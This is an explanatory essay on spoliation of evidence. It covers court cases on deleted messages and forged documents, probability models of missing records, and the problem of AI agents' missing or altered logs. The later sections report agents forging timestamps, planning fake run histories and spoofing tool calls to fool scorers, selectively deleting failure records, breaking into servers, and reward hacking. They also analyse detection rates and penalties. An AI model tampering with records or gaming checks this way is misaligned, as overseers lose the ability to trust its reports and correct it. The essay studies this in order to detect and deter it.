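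The messages were gone, but a forensic examination of McMahon's phone and tablet showed when people had changed the deletion settings. On 5 August 2022, the day the US Justice Department asked WWE for information about the allegations, its co-chief executive Nick Khan set a chat with McMahon to delete messages after an hour. On 10 August, the day of a lunch with Endeavor's chief executive about a possible deal, another executive made the same change. Similar changes coincided with later steps towards the sale. A single coincidence would mean little, but Laster concluded from the whole series that the timing suggested a close connection to the matters in dispute.

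The deletions were also selective, since the executives had changed the settings of individual chats. They argued that a few lost messages could hardly matter when WWE's successor and Endeavor alone had produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster replied that nobody could know how many messages had disappeared, and that the most sensitive ones were probably among them. Losing 1% of a company's messages to a random fault leaves much the same picture, but someone who chooses which 1% to delete could remove every important message.

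Several executives said they weren't familiar with Signal's deletion settings. Laster didn't believe them, because they had changed those settings so often. Khan had also called the app "Langis" ("Signal" backwards) in writing, and testified that he had "no idea" why.

The executives might have deleted messages to hide the alleged misconduct rather than their reasons for the sale. This is a general weakness of adverse inferences, because a person may destroy a record for a bad reason unrelated to the case. Here, other evidence connected the allegations to the sale. In a voicemail to McMahon, Endeavor's chief executive had offered to indemnify him and discussed the investigation.

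Laster presumed five facts about McMahon and Khan, including that the promise of a continued role had influenced McMahon's decisions. They can still rebut these facts at trial, but only with clear and convincing evidence. Laster adopted only some of the facts the stockholders had proposed, and presumed nothing about what the other defendants knew.

### Deletion combined with forgery

In another Delaware case, the surviving evidence included forged documents. In *NICbyte LLC v. StarTop Investments, LLC*, Cook (2026) had to decide whether StarTop, a lender, could enforce loans secured on four properties in California. The borrower's co-chief executive, Jake Soberal, had pledged interests in the properties without the consent of NICbyte, which owned 95% of the venture that held them. StarTop said it was an innocent lender that had relied on Soberal's word.

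StarTop's two principals received a formal request to preserve evidence in June 2023. The available audit data showed email deletions in November and December, around the time NICbyte served its document requests and asked the court to enforce them. One of the principals, Andrew Adler, had also deleted 101,979 text messages from the relevant period, and the pair's Slack messages were gone. Microsoft did not introduce the feature that tracked the email deletions until October 2023, so nobody could establish what had disappeared earlier. Cook had almost no confidence that the deletions had begun only when the tracking did.

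The case involved two sets of forgeries. Soberal had sent StarTop a false five-page version of the venture's agreement that left out NICbyte. StarTop's principals already had the genuine 45-page agreement, which required NICbyte's consent. Adler had separately forged loan documents to show StarTop's investors an interest rate of 2% a month when the borrower was paying 5%. During the lawsuit he moved his false term sheet to the trash, and investigators recovered it from there.

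An altered record can reveal more than a missing one if the original survives. The differences between the forged agreement and the genuine one show that the forger wanted to conceal NICbyte's involvement, whereas a deleted agreement would have shown only that somebody might have had something to hide. Soberal was the forger, so the forgery counts against StarTop only because its principals had seen the genuine agreement and could have compared the two.

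Cook increased the penalties in stages. Before the trial, he made StarTop prove its case by clear and convincing evidence and pay legal costs connected with the deletions. After hearing the witnesses, he also inferred that Soberal had no authority to pledge the properties and that StarTop's principals knew it. He considered ruling against StarTop by default but didn't. Under Delaware law, the known circumstances must reasonably support an adverse inference. This limit is similar to the one in *Armory*, where the jury could not assume a stone too large for the socket.

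The legal blog Delaware Litigation points out that such extreme facts offer little guidance for more ordinary cases, where the loss may be unintentional and the harm less clear.

### Loss during a routine migration

A more ordinary case is *United States ex rel. Staggers v. Medtronic, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two former sales representatives had accused Medtronic, a medical device maker, of causing doctors to submit false Medicare claims for a nerve-stimulating implant. Lawyers will quote the decision for years, according to Minerva26's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic Before the Next Rule* (2026).

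When Medtronic received the complaint in August 2016, it was moving more than a billion emails from an old archive to a new system that normally kept them for two years. Its staff copied all the emails of employees who were already under a legal hold. If an employee was put under a hold later, staff were supposed to retrieve that person's emails from the old archive. This didn't always work, partly because the company had deleted the accounts of some people who had left. Medtronic shut down the old archive in February 2021 and discovered the gaps that August. The court had paused discovery for most of the intervening years, so Medtronic had little reason to search the emails sooner.

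The court found that Medtronic had taken reasonable steps to preserve emails during the migration, so it imposed no sanctions for those losses. But it considered Medtronic negligent for putting eight relevant employees under a legal hold too late and missing a ninth altogether, apparently because staff confused two people with the surname Harris. One marketing executive had lost more than 189,000 emails, and Medtronic recovered 124,026 involving that executive from other people's mailboxes. It recovered some of the other employees' emails the same way, but many thousands were still missing.

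The representatives argued that Medtronic's changing explanations showed an intent to hide evidence. The court attributed the changes to incompetence and poor communication. One manager had described the rules of the new email system when asked about the old one, and had corrected another error after speaking to technical staff. Medtronic's efforts to find replacement emails also suggested that it had not intended to destroy the originals.

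In reaching this view, the court noted that other judges had refused to find intent when the evidence was merely "capable of more than one interpretation". That phrase comes from a 2018 New York decision that also required clear and convincing evidence, the standard *Hoffer* later rejected. Under a preponderance standard, evidence can have an innocent interpretation and still make intent more likely than not. The evidence against Medtronic was weak enough that the difference in standards probably didn't affect the result, but it could in a closer case.

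The court found prejudice from the loss of emails belonging to six of the nine employees, because surviving emails or documents suggested that the lost ones might have helped the representatives. It allowed both sides to present evidence and argument about those losses to a jury, and awarded some legal costs. The jury may draw its own inferences, so the practical difference between this and a formal adverse inference may be smaller than the rule suggests. A juror who learns that a company lost a manager's emails may assume the worst without any instruction from the judge. Allman notes that curative measures that amount to a sanction also require specific intent, but which measures do so is a matter of judgement.

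### How much does a gap prove?

Bayes's rule shows how far a missing record should change an investigator's mind. Let $W$ be the possibility that the party did something wrong, and $M$ the fact that the record is missing. Then

$$P(W \mid M)=\frac{P(M \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(M \mid W)\,P(W)+P(M \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W)}.$$

Suppose 10% of parties in some kind of case did something wrong, and the record is missing in 50% of the cases with wrongdoing and 5% of those without. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 involve wrongdoing, and 50 of those lack the record. Of the other 900, 45 lack it. Wrongdoers therefore account for 50 of the 95 missing records, so a missing record raises the probability of wrongdoing from 10% to about 53%. This is a large increase but far from proof.

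The result depends heavily on how often innocent parties lose the same kind of record.

| Innocent parties missing the record | Missing records among 900 innocent cases | Probability of wrongdoing, given a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 16% |
| 5% | 45 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 98% |

A missing record is more suspicious when the party usually keeps its records well. It needs an explanation if the system loses one record in a thousand, but is barely worth noticing if the system loses almost a third. An investigator should try to measure the loss rate for the same type of record in similar conditions, because a company that rarely loses its invoices may often lose its chat messages.

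The calculation also supports the committee's view of negligence. If a careless party is as likely to lose good records as bad ones, $P(M \mid W)$ and $P(M \mid \text{not } W)$ are equal, and the probability of wrongdoing stays at 10% after the loss.

A court applying Rule 37(e), however, has to decide whether the party destroyed the record deliberately, which is a separate question from wrongdoing. In the example with 5% innocent loss, suppose that wrongdoers also lose 5% of their records by accident, and that only wrongdoers destroy records deliberately. Then wrongdoers lost five of their 50 missing records by accident and destroyed the other 45 deliberately. Those 45 make up 47% of all 95 gaps, so a judge who knew only that the record was missing would have to conclude that deliberate destruction was slightly less likely than not.

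Timing can change that result. Suppose half of all deliberate deletions happen in the week after an opponent asks for documents, while accidental losses are spread evenly over the year. About 22.5 of the 45 deliberate deletions would then fall in that week, but only about one of the 50 accidental losses. If a record disappeared that week, the probability that it was deliberately destroyed would be about 96%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Laster and Cook paid so much attention to dates. Technical traces of a deletion are valuable because they can show when it happened.

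### When is silence bad news?

A party can also have a record and decline to produce it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that others should then assume the worst. Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost but can't fake the proof. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, they will value it at 50. Every seller whose product is better than 50 will then provide proof. Buyers will realise that the remaining products lie between 0 and 50 and value them at 25, so sellers above 25 will also provide proof. This continues until only a seller with the worst product has no reason to provide proof, and buyers value a silent seller's product at 0.

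*Armory* fits this argument well. The goldsmith had received the stone, could easily have shown it to the jury, and would have benefited from doing so if it was of poor quality.

The argument fails when the party may never have had the record, a situation that the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. An honest party with nothing to show then looks the same as one that is hiding something. If all qualities from 0 to 100 are equally common, and a share $q$ of sellers have no proof for reasons unrelated to quality, the process stops at

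$$t=100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}.$$

Sellers with proof of a quality above $t$ disclose it, and buyers value a silent seller's product at $t$. If 1% of sellers have no proof, $t$ is about 9, and about 90% of silent sellers are withholding proof. If 25% have none, $t$ is 33, and only half of silent sellers are withholding proof.

An investigator therefore has to establish that a record probably existed before drawing a conclusion from its absence. This was one of the difficulties in *Hoffer*, where the taser's log gave the judge reason to doubt that a first video had ever existed. Numbered log entries can help establish whether a record existed.

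The argument also assumes that the party has no other reason to withhold the record and knows what the record contains. A company may withhold a document because it includes customers' medical details or a trade secret. If nobody at the company has read a log, the company's failure to keep it reveals little about its contents, since nobody could have discarded the log because of what it contained.

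US law treats withholding evidence separately from losing it. If a party still has the evidence at trial and doesn't present it, a judge may give the jury a traditional "missing evidence" instruction. According to the committee's note in e-Discovery Team, the intent requirement in Rule 37(e) doesn't restrict this instruction.

### Should an adverse inference require intent?

The strongest argument for requiring intent is that a careless party may have lost the very record that would have cleared it, in which case an adverse inference would make the court's findings less accurate. The committee was also concerned about cost, because parties had been spending too much on preserving information for fear of severe sanctions if a judge later decided they hadn't done enough. A company that could lose a lawsuit over one overlooked mailbox has a reason to keep everything, including much that no court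 will ever need.

But intent can be very hard to prove, partly because the lost messages may have included evidence of it. The Second Circuit itself acknowledged that proving such a specific intent "is not easy" and often depends on circumstantial evidence. Requiring proof of intent also leaves the opponent, who usually had no control over the records, to bear much of the harm from carelessness. This was the concern behind *Residential Funding*, and the committee's argument about logic doesn't address it.

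If courts relied only on the factual inference, they would also create a bad incentive. In the earlier example, a gap implies a 98% probability of wrongdoing for a party that almost never loses records, but only 16% for one that loses 30% of them. A party that expected to do something wrong would therefore benefit from keeping poor records in advance, because any later loss would look like its usual disorder.

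A court can respond without guessing what the lost record contained. It can make the careless party pay for the extra investigation, exclude evidence that the lost record might have contradicted, or, where the law allows, shift the burden of proof. Laster explained in the wrestling case that the burden of proof decides who loses when there is too little credible evidence either way, so it is fair to place it on the people who caused the shortage. A defendant with good evidence from another source can still win.

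Even these measures can lead to the wrong result if the careless party has no other evidence. With innocent loss at 30%, 270 of the 320 parties with a missing record have done nothing wrong. A court that ruled against every party with a missing record would be wrong about 84% of the time.

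## What should follow when an AI agent's records are missing or altered?

Suppose an agent reports that it has repaired a payroll program and that all the tests pass, but the log of the run is missing. The operator has to decide separately whether to use the code, whether to trust the agent with similar work, and whether someone should have preserved the log. The code may be sound even if the agent tampered with the log, and the log may be missing because the operator's own server deleted it.

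### Accepting the work

The operator can decide what to do with the code without knowing why the log is missing. To do this, the operator states in advance what evidence a claim needs, such as an external log showing that the final version of the code passed the original tests. If that evidence is missing, the operator doesn't accept the claim, but doesn't conclude that it is false either. Ghosh's PCM protocol does the same for messages between agents when it marks a claim "unproven".

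An operator who refuses to accept work without a log will sometimes refuse the work of an agent that behaved well. Suppose an agent repairs a program correctly and the tests pass, but then a disk fails and destroys the log. Checking the repair again usually takes only a few minutes, because the code survives and the operator can rerun the tests. But if the log was needed to show something about the run itself, such as that the agent never opened a confidential file, the agent has to repeat the whole task. If crashes destroy 1% of logs and a repeat costs $20, the operator will spend about $200 per 1,000 runs repeating the work of agents that behaved well. Accepting unlogged work would save that money, but it would also let a cheating agent get its work accepted by destroying its log.

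Letting an agent retry a task without penalty whenever its log is lost can give it a reason to destroy logs. Suppose an agent passes a task honestly 30% of the time. If it could destroy the log after each failure, it would pass within three attempts about 66% of the time. Operators can guard against this by limiting the number of attempts and checking whether the agent's logs disappear more often after failures than after passes.

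Missing logs also affect published scores. If 60 of 100 runs are logged as passes, 30 are logged as failures and the other ten logs are missing, leaving out the ten gives a pass rate of 67%. The true rate could be anything from 60% to 70%, and publishing that range is more honest.

Withholding acceptance can't reverse what the agent has already done. If the agent may have sent a payment, the operator needs to ask the bank. The rule also doesn't protect against false evidence, since a spoofed tool call can satisfy it until someone checks the call against another source.

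### What could stand in for intent?

An agent can falsify a record without trying to hide anything. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a test social media site and make the post's "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself the same control, and changed the time. A forensic examiner would call this a forged timestamp, but the agent forged it because the task required it.

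Under Rule 37(e), a court can impose the harshest measures only if it finds that a party intended to deprive its opponent of information. Whether an AI model can have intentions in that sense is a hard philosophical question, but an operator can usually avoid it. The operator mainly needs to work out whether the model will delete or alter records again, and whether it would have left this record alone if it had been harmless.

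The agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of intent. In the July 2026 incident, one agent considered creating a "sanitized fake trajectory", a false history of its run that left out the shortcut it had used, in case the scorer collected the file. It's hard to think of an innocent explanation for this. OpenAI also found that its models' reasoning was "highly explicit" about attempts to deceive graders.

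An agent's reasoning text may be incomplete. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning, and container resets erased parts of the July transcripts. Agents may also write differently if they expect someone to read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the July agents did not worry about this partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. The absence of a stated plan to deceive is therefore only weak evidence of innocence, even though a stated plan is strong evidence of guilt.

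Which files an agent deleted can be informative even when it wrote nothing. Suppose an agent has 50 output files, five of which record failures, and deletes exactly those five. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since deleting five files at random would pick that set about once in 2.1 million attempts. But an innocent cleanup rule could also select them. The testing program may store failures in a temporary folder, so an instruction to empty that folder would remove the same five files. Rerunning a failed test may also overwrite the failure with a pass. The investigator should look for the simplest innocent rule that would have selected the same files. Such a rule is harder to find if the passing results had the same age and format and were in the same folder.

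The operator can test a model in a way that courts can't test a person, by putting it in the same situation many times and changing one detail. The operator might run a task 50 times with a file that records a failure, then 50 times with an otherwise identical file that records a pass. If the model deletes the failure record in 18 runs and the pass record in two, the recorded result probably affects whether it deletes the file. If it deletes each record in 18 runs, it probably tends to delete such files whatever they record.

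Without that comparison, repetition shows only that the behaviour is stable. A badly worded instruction to tidy up could produce the same deletion every time. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the experiment as a test. Sometimes nobody can run the experiment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents researchers from using this experiment to learn why the model acted as it did.

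Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview suggests that interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, can help when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention concealment. To use it as evidence, investigators would need to know how often activity associated with concealment also appears during ordinary cleanup. Suppose ten of 1,000 cleanups conceal something, and a "concealment" pattern is active in nine of those ten and in 10% of the others. The pattern would then appear in 108 cleanups, only nine of which involve concealment. For most commercial models, only the developer can examine the internal activity, so in a dispute the developer might have to give evidence about its own product.

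How much evidence an operator needs depends on what it plans to do. Removing an agent's permission to delete logs has little downside, so reasonable suspicion is enough. Withdrawing a model from use, or announcing publicly that it deceives people, requires much stronger evidence, ideally from sources that could not all be wrong for the same reason.

### Routine cleanup

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program and leave the folder tidy. The first test run fails, the agent fixes the fault, and the second run passes. The agent then deletes all 14 output files, including the record of the failure, and reports that the tests pass.

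The operator can run the tests again and accept the code if they pass. Deleting the test results is almost no evidence about the agent's honesty, because the user asked for a tidy folder, the agent removed passing and failing results alike, and agents routinely leave early failures out of their reports. Even if it had kept the results of the second run, it might have been deleting the earlier ones because they were out of date.

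The case changes if one test was still failing when the agent deleted the test output and reported that everything passed, because the deleted file contradicted the report. A request to tidy up might still explain the deletion, but not the false claim. The operator should reject the work and find out whether the model does this in other runs.

In both versions, if the operator needed those files for an audit, it made a mistake by keeping the only copies in a folder that the agent had instructions to clean.

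### Tampering aimed only at a scorer

The July agents made their purpose clear, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the check they had in mind did not exist. When a method for spoofing tool calls appeared on the message board, one agent asked whether the technique could fake a flag capture. The agents that had developed it said it could, though at first they advised against trying it.

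Such conduct can deceive people even if the agents were only trying to outwit a program during a test of hacking skill, because people rely on the scorer's results. OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a false pass could have misled its staff about the model's abilities. The spoofed entries also made the transcripts less reliable for the investigators, whom the agents apparently hadn't considered.

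An operator in this position should throw out any score that depends on a falsified entry. It can also conclude that the agents falsified records deliberately, since they explained what they were doing. This evidence doesn't show that they would have lied to a human reviewer, but the operator has no good reason to assume they wouldn't. It should check the same model's other records against independent sources, whoever those records were written for.

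### When does tampering pay?

Rewards and penalties affect how often these cases arise. Let a pass be worth 1 to an agent and an honest report of failure be worth $h$. If the agent tampers, the operator detects it with probability $d$ and imposes a penalty $L$. Otherwise the agent passes. For an agent that can't complete the task honestly, tampering pays when

$$(1-d)-dL>h,$$

which is the same as

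$$d<\frac{1-h}{1+L}.$$

If an honest report of failure receives no reward ($h=0$) and detected tampering carries no extra penalty ($L=0$), an agent that has failed does better by tampering than by reporting honestly unless detection is certain. With $h=0.2$ and $L=1$, that advantage disappears once the operator detects 40% of cases.

| Penalty if detected | Honest failure worth 0 | Honest failure worth 0.2 | Honest failure worth 0.5 |
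|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% | 10% |

Each percentage is the detection rate at which tampering stops being worthwhile. An operator that can't detect more tampering can instead lower that rate by making honesty more valuable or raising the penalty.

The July agents believed they were in the top left corner of this table. Those that had already seen a calculated flag expected to score nothing whatever they did next. Other agents recruited them for experiments that could crash the recruits' runs, and one recruiter argued that a "poisoned" agent faced "NO scoring value loss". An agent has nothing to lose by trying another method if being caught leaves it no worse off than failing.

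This calculation describes what a reward scheme encourages, whether or not agents perform it themselves. In a training example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the testing system, copied the original into its answer and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. A model may carry such a habit into later runs where it has nothing to gain.

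The formula also treats the chance of detection as fixed, but an agent with enough time may work to reduce it. The July agents expected a strict check, and many responded by spending days working on better ways to evade it.

Large penalties become harmful if the operator sometimes accuses honest agents. Suppose it wrongly penalises a share $f$ of honest failure reports. Such a report is then worth

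$$(1-f)h-fL.$$

With $h=0.2$, $L=4$ and $f=5\%$, the value of honestly reporting failure is $0.19-0.20=-0.01$, slightly worse than earning nothing. The detection rate needed to deter tampering rises from 16% to about 20%. This is a reason to penalize only tampering that the operator can demonstrate, because a penalty for every missing log would also penalize honest agents for disk failures.

Penalties can also lead models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave (Baker et al., 2025).

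### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Some agents tamper when they can't complete a task honestly, so another response is to give them an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one cause of the July incident. OpenAI had seen the problem develop earlier. On 8 May it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to break into the package server to get online.

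OpenAI now plans to reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the formula, this raises $h$. It may help, since GPT-5 cheated far less in one ImpossibleBench experiment when it could hand an impossible task to a person. But that experiment changed the agent's options during a run, while OpenAI plans to change the agent's training. OpenAI's August account reports no measurements of the new training's effect on record tampering.

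To reward an agent for correctly recognising a broken task, the grader has to be able to verify that the task is broken. Some of the ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved may have been very hard rather than broken. Wijk and colleagues point out that it isn't always easy to tell whether a particular flaw allows a break-in.

If the reward for stopping and reporting failure is too high, agents may give up on tasks they could have completed. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, reporting failure earns $h$, and a further attempt has a 30% chance of success but takes effort equivalent to a reward of 0.1. The agent can still report failure afterwards, so trying raises its expected reward by $0.3(1-h)$. This gain is 0.24 when $h$ is 0.2, which justifies the effort, but only 0.06 when $h$ is 0.8, so the agent does better by stopping at once. Operators could limit this problem by mixing in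 tasks they know to be solvable and tasks they have deliberately broken, then measuring how often the agent stops on each.

Instructions may also help. OpenAI found that its ChatGPT system prompt and the software around the model could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The experiment didn't measure tampering with records, but it suggests that the July agents' behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI ran them.

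### What operators have to keep

Operators can also lose or omit evidence themselves. The July transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, a gap that no agent caused. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps in the time available.

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, who develop the systems or sell them under their own names, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Article 26 will give a similar duty to deployers, who use the systems in their work.

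Those duties don't apply yet. Under amendments in force by late July 2026, they start on the same dates as Article 12's recording requirement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. An ordinary programming agent will usually fall outside the listed uses, so even after 2027 the Act may not require anyone to keep the log of an agent that edits tests.

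Article 73 is the closest thing in the Act to a rule against spoliation. After a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its original starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027.

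A duty not to alter a system can conflict with the need to stop an attack. OpenAI faced this problem on 5 July, when it discovered that agents had taken over its package server. It took the server offline and later rebuilt it, which cleared the agents' first message board, but it had preserved the old server's storage. The people leading the response didn't yet know about the message board, although another OpenAI team had seen an agent using it in late May. Copying the storage before making repairs can protect evidence that nobody yet recognises as important.

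### Court orders to preserve AI logs

In the United States, the most prominent dispute over AI logs concerns what ChatGPT wrote to its users. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train models and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other news organisations later joined. Users' conversation logs could show how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles.

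On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, every output log it would normally have deleted from then on (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Willison reported that it also covered answers OpenAI supplied to other companies' software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI called keeping chats that users wanted to delete an "unprecedented" violation of privacy.

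Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This inference about users' motives made the deleted chats potentially relevant, but it did not suggest that OpenAI wanted to hide them.

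Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* indicates that the preservation order was to last until the court decided otherwise, and that the court had revisited it by October 2025. The dispute then moved to which logs OpenAI had to hand over. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order to produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

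The news organisations asked for sanctions again in July 2026. In their memorandum, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and continued deleting after the May 2025 order. They also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions more, making them impossible to search, and told the court that it had no means of searching its logs when it had already done so. Wang had referred at a February hearing to an "ongoing issue" about compliance with her order, but that remark wasn't a finding against OpenAI. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that the company didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

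The News Plaintiffs also say that deletions forced OpenAI to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats, about 5%, with others. How much this could distort the sample depends on what the lost chats contained. Suppose that 1% of the chats in the final sample reproduce news articles. If the lost chats were typical, the rate in the original sample would also have been 1%. If 3% of the lost chats reproduced articles, it would have been 1.1%, and if all of them did, about 6%. The size of a loss therefore limits how much it can change an overall rate, but even a small loss can remove a particular conversation that an investigator needs to find.

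The News Plaintiffs base their request partly on Rule 37(e) and partly on Rule 37(b), which lets a judge punish a party for disobeying a court order. Under Rule 37(b), a judge can make an adverse finding without finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of information. An operator that loses logs after a specific order to keep them may therefore be in a worse position than one that loses them under the general duty to preserve evidence.

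### Who answers for an agent's deletion?

An AI agent can't be a party to a lawsuit, so it has no duty of its own to preserve evidence. If it deletes a log that its operator had a duty to keep, the other side will seek a remedy from the operator. The cases discussed here involved deletion by people or by automatic schedules, so they don't settle whether a court could treat an agent's purpose in deleting a log as the operator's.

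One argument for attributing an agent's deletion of records to its operator is that companies generally answer for what employees do in the course of their work, and shouldn't escape responsibility by giving the same job to software. But an agent may delete a log to get a better score on its task, without considering any lawsuit. The operator may not have wanted the log deleted and may even have needed it for its own defence. Calling this an intent to deprive the opponent of evidence would stretch the wording of Rule 37(e) a long way.

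Courts may be able to avoid the question by looking at what the operator's staff knew and allowed. The table shows how the existing rules would apply under that approach, assuming the operator already had a duty to keep the log and no other copy survives.

| What the operator did | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Stored the log outside the agent's reach, but the agent broke in through an unknown flaw | The operator may have taken reasonable steps, so Rule 37(e) would allow no sanction |
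| Left the only copy where the agent could delete it | Probably negligence, so a federal judge could repair any harm to the opponent |
| Knew that its agents deleted logs and did nothing | Possibly recklessness, which can support an adverse inference in Delaware |
| Told the agent to delete the log to keep it from the opponent | Intent to deprive, which permits the harshest measures |

The precautions considered reasonable will change as the risk becomes better known. An operator's argument that nobody could expect agents to tamper with their own logs is much weaker than it might have been before July 2026, because OpenAI and outside investigators have since published detailed accounts of agents doing it. Once an operator expects a lawsuit, its instructions to preserve evidence should cover its agents as well as its staff. It would need to copy temporary environments before they disappear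 and suspend the agents' permission to delete relevant files.

Many operators run agents on another company's model, and each company may assume that the other is keeping the records. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI disclaimed possession and control of its business customers' ChatGPT logs. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs of answers supplied to other companies' software. A business that relied on its supplier's copy could find that the record of its agent's work had been deleted after 30 days. The business might have a contract claim against the supplier, but it would still have to explain the missing log to the court.
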